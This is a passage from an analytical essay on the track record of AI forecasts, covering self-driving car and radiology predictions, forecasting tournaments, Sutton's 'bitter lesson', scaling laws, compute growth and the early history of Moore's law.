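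All six forecasts from before 1980 had time horizons shorter than the 30-year median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1/2⁶, or 1.6%. The early pioneers were probably unusually optimistic, but forecasts made before and after 2000 cover a similar range of time horizons.

### Who publishes a prediction?

People who expect human-level AI in fifteen years probably write about it more often than people who expect it in a hundred, because a nearer date makes a more exciting article. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, who only had to answer a question. About half the surveys gave later dates than the public statements, and the difference was on the order of a decade.

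AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) distinguishes publication bias from a selection bias that a survey of experts cannot remove, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. The group guessed that publication bias makes the median date less than a decade too early, and that selecting forecasters from an optimistic population can add around two decades to the error. These rough estimates suggest moving an AGI researcher's published date some years later rather than ignoring it.

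The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 forecasts to three sources: the first AI scientists, a group of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. The futurists read each other's work and wrote to each other, so their forecasts weren't independent.

### Self-driving cars

Promises about products are easier to check than promises about human-level AI. Around 2016, several companies gave dates for self-driving cars:

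- Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls.
- Ford announced in August 2016 that it would mass-produce cars with no steering wheel or pedals for taxi services in 2021.
- John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote in September 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

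All three predictions failed. A Tesla owner reported a coast-to-coast drive without interventions in the last days of 2025, eight years late and with a person still supervising. Ford shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Human drivers still provide nearly all of Lyft's rides.

Yet driverless taxis do exist. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, or about 57,000 a day. Uber was then handling around 40 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide, about 700 times as many.

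The engineers were thus a few years late in building a car that could drive itself somewhere, but the executives' forecasts of how many people would ride in one were much further off. A demonstration has to work on only one route, while a taxi service has to handle anything unusual that happens on its streets, and the company has to buy cars, map cities, satisfy regulators and stay in business after accidents. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, about a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

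### The radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. But Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 that year.

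Hinton's remark combined a forecast about software with career advice, and the forecast was partly right. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, and some were very good at particular jobs. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, using AI to help read mammograms reduced doctors' reading workload by 44% without missing more cancers. But each product typically detects a few conditions in one kind of image, and it may do worse at a hospital with different scanners.

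The advice was bad even where the software worked well, because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. When scans become faster to read, doctors may also order more of them. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

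Someone who took his advice in 2016 would have avoided a profession that later had record vacancies. This mistake came from assuming that the job consisted of reading images, so even a perfect forecast of how well software reads images would not have prevented it.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a cofounder of the company that makes Roomba vacuums, thought such promises were absurd. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He has scored them every New Year since, and plans to continue until 2050. Many have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so an event that happens sooner would show that he was too skeptical.

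His skepticism about physical robots has held up well. He predicted that before 2030 nobody would sell a robot, even an expensive one, that could get around almost any American home, and that robots wouldn't provide general physical help to the elderly before 2028. Neither prediction looks wrong so far. He also predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in ten major American cities before 2025, and they didn't.

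Brooks was too pessimistic about driverless taxis in a single city. In 2018 he said that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. In his next scorecard, Brooks acknowledged that this looked like what he had described, eight years early. He added that people at Waymo could still help the cars remotely and that the pickup points were less flexible than a human driver's.

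His most interesting prediction was that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later gave himself credit for this because of ChatGPT and similar language models. Those models did become the next big thing in 2023, but they use deep learning, so a strict grader would not give him credit. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar problem with Kurzweil. His old predictions did surprisingly well when volunteers graded them, but his own grades were very inaccurate.

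"No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right. Most of the inventions on a list like this will not appear in any given year, so a person who always expects nothing new will often be correct. Brooks deserves more credit for the predictions he made when Musk, Ford and Lyft were saying the opposite than for the ones nobody disputed.

### Forecasters who promised too little

In several tests, people whose only job was to forecast accurately underestimated AI progress, so AI forecasters do not always promise too much.

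In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, arranged a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One was MATH, a set of problems from high school math competitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected the best model to get 12.7% right by June 2022 and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got about 50%.

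Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023 and also published his own forecasts. The result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a result that low or lower. The result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, fell at his 66th percentile. Both are close to the middle, so he had promised neither too much nor too little. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), he and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best, and machine learning researchers improved in the second year. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, kept underestimating progress.

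The largest test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and others were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that helped others improve their forecasts. There were 172 questions, some about the year 2100. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known.

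Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
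| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The ratios between the columns, 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, are evidence that the experts understood AI better, but the four results are not independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if they were would give about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence. The true figure is somewhere between a single ratio of about 3 and 65, and probably nearer the lower end.

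The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So these forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every field.

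Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction as the benchmarks. Grace surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, and about 17% of those she contacted in 2022 responded, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Those respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. When her group ran a larger survey in late 2023, a little over a year later, the date was 2047, which suggests that the 2022 respondents had not expected anything like ChatGPT so soon.

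### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The newest forecasts have missed in both directions. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four coauthors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They forecast that by mid-2025 the best system would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best reached about 75%. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the story. At that rate, progress expected to take 12 months would take about 18. The group was grading itself, but its conclusion is easier to trust because it went against its own forecast.

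Other forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. In a survey by the group AI Digest around the end of 2024, the median participant expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached about $30 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks more than 300 experts about AI. Most of its questions concern 2030 or 2040, so few have answers yet, but one does. In results published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came a year later. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the 15 years, they would have given the first year 4%. The early success is therefore surprising,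 but a single case can't show that 60% was a poor estimate.

### Do the errors depend on what people forecast?

These cases suggest a simple rule: people underestimate future benchmark scores and overestimate how soon the technology will be in use. The rule fits MATH, the Mathematical Olympiad, self-driving cars and radiology. It also makes sense, because a developer can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, while a hospital or taxi company has to change its equipment, staff and insurance, and sometimes needs a change in the law.

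But *AI 2027* was too optimistic about a benchmark, and AI Digest's participants were too pessimistic about revenue. Chatbots and coding assistants also had to be deployed, and they spread quickly because a new customer needs only a computer and a credit card. Whether a forecast is about a test or the market seems to matter less than whether the technology has to operate in the physical world or replace an entire job.

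The rule also mixes up what was forecast with who was forecasting. The failed promises about cars came from executives with something to sell, while the benchmark forecasts that proved too low came from people rewarded for accuracy. If Lyft's president had predicted MATH scores, he might have overestimated those as well. But the people who answered the climate questions had nothing to sell, and they still overestimated the spread of new machinery. This is some evidence that physical deployment is slower than people expect, whoever is forecasting.

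Forecasts of wider economic effects are the hardest to grade. The wording of the question alone can move the answer by decades. In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about fully automating every *occupation*, they gave the same odds for 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so it's hard to see how both answers could be right. Someone grading these forecasts in 2050 could find the researchers too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which question they used.

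### Does being right about next year help with 2100?

The tournament allowed a partial test of whether we could use forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions to decide whom to believe about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with that person's estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters did not share a view about the risk from AI or any of the other risks.

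This shows only that short-term forecasting skill, as measured so far, doesn't favor either side. Such skill could still be useful for long-term questions, because the outcomes for 2100 are unknown. The test was also fairly weak. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

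Forecasting skill may not carry over to predictions about human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts do well when they soon learn whether they were right and can adjust. Weather forecasters find out the next day. A person who predicts human-level AI may wait thirty years for one result, and by then has usually stopped making predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore recommends frequent contests on questions that resolve in six to 24 months. These would at least show which forecasters understand the pace of AI, rather than other subjects such as the price of hydrogen.

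One disagreement from the tournament will be settled by 2030. The experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same, so it gives no reason to prefer either estimate. But the superforecasters' errors on the four AI questions were all in the same direction and larger than the experts' errors. That is a good reason to think 1% was too low, but it is only weak evidence that a company's launch date for a household robot is too late.

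## The argument that more computation always won

Some people expect AI to keep improving because developers keep giving it more computation, which they say has worked better than human ingenuity throughout the history of the field. They usually cite Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He wrote that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin."

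He described a pattern with four steps:

1. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their program.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

Sutton gave four examples. Chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers designed detectors for edges and simple solids until neural networks learned better ones from data.

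His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. A method that can use the extra computation will improve without any new ideas, while a program made of handwritten rules will barely improve. But a research project usually lasts only a few years, and in that time adding knowledge looks more effective.

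This argument is better than most track-record arguments because it includes a cause people can check. But Sutton chose the four examples himself, and more computation won in all of them.

### Two bigger claims

People often use Sutton's essay to support claims it doesn't make. The ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes a "soft" reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. People who hold the hard reading today usually mean that larger versions of current models will be enough for human-level AI. That claim doesn't follow from the soft reading, because the next method to exploit computation might not be a language model.

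The claim that more computation wins is different from the claim that the largest model wins, because a developer can also use computation in other ways, such as training a small model for longer. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, observe that people increasingly treat something like the second claim as common sense.

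The essayist Gwern Branwen made an early case for the hard reading in 2020, when he defended what he called the scaling hypothesis. He argued that simple neural networks, if made very large and trained on enormous amounts of data, become more general and capable and acquire abilities that many researchers thought would need complicated designs. His main evidence was OpenAI's GPT-3, which could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

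This view was unfashionable in 2020, but it has held up well. The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks that start by learning to predict text. We can't conclude from them that scale alone was enough, because developers also changed how they train the models. The story also has some survivorship bias, since we hear much less about companies that made big bets on other ideas and lost. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen quotes Branwen's description of OpenAI as a startup betting that the hypothesis was true. Branwen added that OpenAI would be "an also-ran footnote" if the bet failed.

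### What the winning systems knew

Sutton's examples are less pure than his summary suggests, since most of the winners combined computation with a good deal of human knowledge.

| System | How it used computation | Human knowledge it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, speech recognition, 1976 | Searched a network of about 15,000 states | Handwritten grammar and pronunciations |
| Deep Blue, chess, 1997 | Examined about 200 million positions a second | About 8,000 features for judging a position |
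| AlexNet, image recognition, 2012 | Learned from 1.2 million images | Convolution, and labels that people had given the images |
| AlphaGo, Go, 2016 | Search and self-play | About 30 million positions from human games, and handmade features |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, 2017 | Search and 4.9 million games against itself | The rules of Go and the symmetry of the board |
| AlphaFold 2, protein shapes, 2020 | Trained for about 11 days on 128 processor cores | Biology, geometry and about 170,000 structures from laboratories |

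Of the examples, Deep Blue fits the argument worst. A rook is usually worth less when a pawn blocks its path, but Deep Blue's programmers taught it to make an exception when the pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen says this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. The programmers added many others after experts studied games that the machine's predecessors had lost. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, and guesses that a program that taught itself from the rules alone would have lost badly to it on the computers of 1997.

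**Convolution** is a much smaller piece of knowledge. A convolutional network applies the same small detector to every part of a picture. If a layer produces one output for each pixel of a 224-by-224 picture, connecting every pixel to every output takes about 2.5 billion weights, while a three-by-three detector needs nine. The designers can save this much because they assume that nearby pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Sutton mentions convolution and says that modern networks use little else of this kind. In 2020 Google researchers dropped most of it too. Their network did worse than convolutional ones when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million.

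AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero are the best evidence for Sutton's argument. AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so some of the improvement came from that rather than from dropping the human games.

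AlphaFold is a useful test because it came after Sutton's essay, so he could not have chosen it. It predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It compares that sequence with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together are often close in the folded protein. Its designers also built in facts about distances in three-dimensional space. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who credits rapid progress in protein folding and several other fields to combining domain knowledge with machine learning. Rezende thinks the bitter lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. AlphaFold 3 later dropped some of the built-in geometry but still used related sequences.

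In these cases, designers usually needed less built-in knowledge as they got more computation and data. That rule is weaker than Sutton's, and it includes no timescale. As Nielsen complains, "ultimately" in Sutton's essay might mean five years or a hundred, so the essay is no guide to which method to choose for the next decade.

### Efforts that grew and lost

Sutton's list has no examples of projects that grew enormously and still lost. Without them, nobody can tell how often scaling works.

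The most famous is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. He wanted to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with, including basic facts such as that people stop buying things after they die. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had roughly 30 million facts and rules, 120 times his estimate. It had taken about 2,000 person-years, almost six times his estimate, and $200 million. The company behind it found some customers, but Cyc never came to learn mostly by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would in the 1990s.

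Cyc refutes the idea that any approach wins if people scale it far enough. But it supports Sutton's argument, because Lenat scaled up handwritten knowledge rather than learning, and human labor doesn't get cheaper every year as computation does. A defender of Cyc could reply that nobody ever tried it on a large scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, Anthropic would spend Cyc's forty-year budget in about two days. Still, it's hard to see how more money would have removed the need for people to write the rules.

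A project that scaled up learning and lost is a harder case for Sutton. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, and the network became famous for a unit that had learned to respond to cats. In the same year, three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games. On a collection of about 9 million images in some 10,000 categories, Google's network chose the right category 19.2% of the time and the Toronto team's network 32.6%. A graphics card does far more arithmetic than a processor core, so the gap in computation was much smaller than the gap in hardware. But AlexNet used convolution, which applies the same detectors across the whole picture, whereas the Google team had deliberately let their network learn separate detectors for each part. The smaller project won partly because its designers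 built in more knowledge.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) reports in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that within a year, another team had done the cat task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. That result supports Sutton's mechanism, because the method that had needed a data center soon became cheap.

### Can the rule be wrong?

Once a method has won, someone can nearly always describe it as the more general one. People can cite AlphaFold as evidence for Sutton's view because it learns, or against it because it contains so much knowledge of biology.

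Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. Dismissing these examples because they aren't AI comes close to defining AI as whatever handwritten programs are bad at. His other counterexample is factoring large numbers into primes, where he thinks better mathematics has achieved far more than faster chips. If a 100-digit number is the product of two 50-digit primes, finding them by trying one divisor after another could take around 10⁵⁰ divisions, which no computer could ever finish. An ordinary computer using modern algorithms can find them within hours.

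Language models are a harder case for the rule because people have treated them as its greatest success. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge." He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, and said this would be "another instance of the bitter lesson."

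So if language models stay ahead, their supporters can count that as a win for computation, and if something else replaces them, Sutton can do the same. If people would treat either outcome as confirmation, the outcome has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

Part of the confusion is about whose knowledge we mean. Sutton's essay is about researchers who build their own understanding of a problem into a program. Nobody wrote the rules of English grammar into GPT-3, so it supports him on that point. But its training text was full of other people's knowledge. ICLR Blogposts argues that this makes language models different from chess and Go programs, which can generate as many games as they need by playing themselves, while people have to write the text. On this view, scaling has made AI *more* dependent on human knowledge. Language models are therefore evidence that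 experts needn't write their knowledge down as rules, but not that AI can do without that knowledge.

Sutton's forecast about learning from experience would be a much better test if it included a date and a task. For example, it could say that by 2035 the best programming systems will no longer begin by learning from text that people wrote. He also told Patel that starting with human knowledge and adding scalable learning has "always turned out to be bad" in practice. That was eventually true of AlphaGo. But the models behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 began with human text, and no system without it has come close to them. Sutton might not accept this counterexample, because he regards mathematics as more like planning than like learning how the physical world works.

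Patel asked Sutton whether the bitter lesson would still hold once AI systems were doing the research. Sutton called it an observation about 70 years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years."

### What scaling laws predict

People who expect scaling to continue also have evidence from scaling laws, which Sutton did not mention in 2019. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it.

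These laws mostly predict *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave a probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. The average over many words is the model's loss, so lower is better. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that the loss falls with training computation *C* roughly as

loss = *k* × *C*^(−0.05), where *k* is a constant.

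Under the scaling laws, ten times more computation cuts the loss by about 11%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small, cheap models to estimate how well a very expensive one will perform.

Even so, the first laws led to bad advice. They suggested that developers with more computation should spend most of it on larger models rather than more data. With 100 times the computation, a developer would have made the model about 29 times larger and used only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team repeated the analysis more carefully and found that size and data should grow at the same rate, by a factor of ten each in this example. This meant that GPT-3 had been trained on too little text for its size. To check this, DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same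 amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

Most people care about whether a model can write a program or answer a medical question, not about its loss, and these abilities are harder to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found many scaling estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaling laws empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees, and warns that they may fail at scales nobody has tried. It gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved about as much as the laws implied.

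Predictions look better for the best models than for the average model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues examined about 7,000 versions of language models. They estimated the score that 98% of models fell below at each amount of training computation, then checked whether the same was true of models released in the following months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the estimated score stayed within two percentage points of 98%. The largest exception was mathematics, where newer models kept beating the estimate.

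This is good evidence that computation sets a rough limit on what a model can do with current methods. But the team only compared models within a range of computation they had already seen. Predicting what a model a hundred times larger will do requires extrapolating beyond that range.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker is the best-known critic of the idea that bigger models are better. According to Fortune (2026), she argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that smaller models with better training can outperform much larger ones. She has a commercial interest in the question as a founder of Adaption Labs, a startup looking for alternatives to sheer scale.

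A summary of Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* gives two examples of a smaller model outperforming a larger one, both of which also appear in her 2024 paper. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also plotted scores from a public leaderboard and found that more and more models with over 13 billion parameters did worse than the best model below that size.

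The pairs show that the largest model does not always win. The leaderboard plot is less persuasive, because it compares the best small model with every large one. The best small score so far can never fall, and anyone can submit a mediocre large model, so the number of large models beaten by the best small one would probably rise even if large models kept their advantage.

Supporters of scaling reply that the small models learned from more data with better methods. We can check the claim about data, because the computation used to train a language model is about 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The table applies this formula to three of Hooker's models and a more recent one, Qwen3 8B.

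| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation, in arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 38 × 10²³ |
| Llama-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 17 × 10²³ |

Llama-3 8B is much smaller than BLOOM, but Meta used almost twice as much computation to train it. If it beats BLOOM, that is hardly evidence against the value of computation. Falcon is a problem for this reply, because Llama-3 8B did better than Falcon with only about a fifth of the computation. Data quality and training methods must explain that result.

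Such improvements are normal. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from two to 22 months. A new model should therefore often beat an older one trained with more computation. This is compatible with Sutton's argument, because better general training methods are different from handwritten knowledge about language, and developers can combine them with more computation. But these improvements make it misleading to credit computation alone for the progress.

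Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's leaderboard comparison with newer models and found that the result depends on the test. They estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters now score about 94% on a test of hard math problems, up from 3% at the start of their data. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, the best models of that size reach only about 52%, and larger ones are still clearly ahead. This makes sense if a model needs many parameters to store facts but fewer to learn problem-solving methods.

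Even the progress in math may owe a lot to computation. Zhang and colleagues found that the best math scores rose mainly among models trained with a lot of computation, with little sign of improvement among those trained with less. Some "small" models are small only in their number of parameters, as the bottom row of the table shows.

### The price of each improvement

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the same scaling laws look impressive or terrible depending on what one measures. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each noticeably better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much computation. In most fields, people who needed 70 times the resources for the next visible improvement would conclude that their method was failing.

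The formula for loss shows the same pattern. Multiplying the computation by 70 multiplies the loss by 70^(−0.05), or about 0.81, a reduction of 19%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation. Charts often obscure this because they use a logarithmic scale, on which each step along the axis means ten times more computation. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given loss, by Ord's figures to about a third each year, but halving that loss still takes about a million times as much.

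How bad this is depends on the unit, however. A loss of 6 corresponds to giving the right word a probability of about 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 makes that probability about twenty times higher. Neither scale measures what the better model is worth to a customer, and Ord accepts that real-world benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. Developers weren't discouraged, he explains, because in 2020 they could still spend thousands of times more than anyone had spent on a machine learning experiment, and the possible reward was automating much of human work.

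Ord's argument is a useful correction to forecasts that extrapolate progress over time. If each step needs a constant multiple of the previous computation, steady progress requires exponential growth in resources. When that growth slows, progress from scaling will slow too, even if the scaling laws still hold exactly.

### What developers have scaled since 2024

Model size stopped being a good measure of scaling soon after GPT-4. The number of parameters had grown from 117 million in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, but Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading models at the end of 2024 were about ten times smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation for its initial training on text than GPT-4.5 had. Transformer reports that people who still believe in scaling explain these changes by saying that companies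 needed time to build larger data centers and that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance.

One of those ways was reinforcement learning, and another was to have the model use more computation while answering, by writing out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's o1 combined the two in September 2024, and its scores on a math contest rose smoothly with both kinds of computation. But Ord notes that the chart of these scores again used a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by the same factor.

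Both developments fit Sutton's essay, which recommended learning and search. They fit the hard reading less well, because people who only made GPT-4 larger would have missed them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel raises the further complication that companies build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. This looks like the first step of Sutton's pattern, in which researchers add knowledge for a quick gain. If the pattern holds, a model that can learn on the job will eventually make this work pointless.

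The combination of methods has kept working so far. The evidence includes the mathematical results of 2026 and a new record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models implied. Anyone who said in 2025 that progress from scaling was over was wrong about the following year, at least if "scaling" includes these newer uses of computation.

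It is less clear how long computation can keep growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the falling cost of computation, Sutton's mechanism, accounts for only a small part of this growth. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems grow by a factor of 3.55 a year, with cheaper computation contributing a factor of 1.4 and rising budgets a factor of about 2.5. It projects that, at the current pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which companies probably couldn't afford unless AI had become far more useful by then. Econlib suggests that people who underestimated AI progress may have misjudged how much money others would put into it.

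Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly six times. It sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they aren't statistically significant. The leading companies can grow faster than the total supply for a while by buying a larger share of the chips. Once they own most of them, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on world production.

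The following table shows how long another 70-fold increase, the amount that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, would take at different rates.

| Growth in computation per year | Time for a 70-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 5 times, as in training runs since 2020 | 2.6 years |
| 2.5 times, as in chip sales since 2024 | 4.6 years |
| 1.4 times, from falling cost alone | 12.6 years |

More efficient use of the chips could shorten these times. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of only 2.6. Greater capacity to run models helps when they use more computation to answer questions. It also helps with reinforcement learning, since a model has to produce many attempts before developers can reward the good ones.

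## The argument that predictions of the end of Moore's law always failed

For decades, engineers have predicted that chipmakers would soon be unable to fit more transistors, the tiny electronic switches in computers, onto a chip. Chipmakers have kept fitting more on, and some people conclude that predictions of an end to AI scaling will fail too.

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should have to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip over more of them, but with too many, so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. The number that minimized this cost was then about 50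 and had been doubling every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling every year for another ten years, reaching about 65,000 in 1975.

In *The End of Moore's Law*, Brooks counts only four real data points behind Moore's forecast for 1975. But the most complex 1975 chip on Moore's chart had about 32,000 components, so the forecast was off by only a factor of two.

That year Moore looked at where the growth had come from. According to *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore 2006), a little over half came from larger chips and smaller components. The rest came from "cleverness," mostly squeezing out wasted space, and the newest memory chips had no wasted space left. He therefore predicted that the number of components would soon double only every two years. But he didn't expect the slowdown until about 1980 because, as he later wrote, he "knew too much." Intel, which he had cofounded, had denser memory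 chips nearly ready. Stray radiation from their packaging turned out to erase data, so Intel dropped them, and growth slowed at once.

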